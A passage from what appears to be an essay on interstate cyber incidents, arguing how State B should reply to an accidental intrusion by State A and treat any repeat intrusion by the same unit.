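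State B should put all this in its reply, so that State A's ministers know what they would lose by reading the files or holding back a password. It should also tell them how it will respond if another agent from the same unit turns up in its networks after the new rule takes effect. State B held back the first time because State A was going to fix the problem, and it would have no reason to hold back again, even though the second intrusion might be as accidental as the first. It should treat that intrusion as State A's own act without waiting to learn whether anyone ordered it, but keep answering the telephone, since there would be new passwords to cancel.
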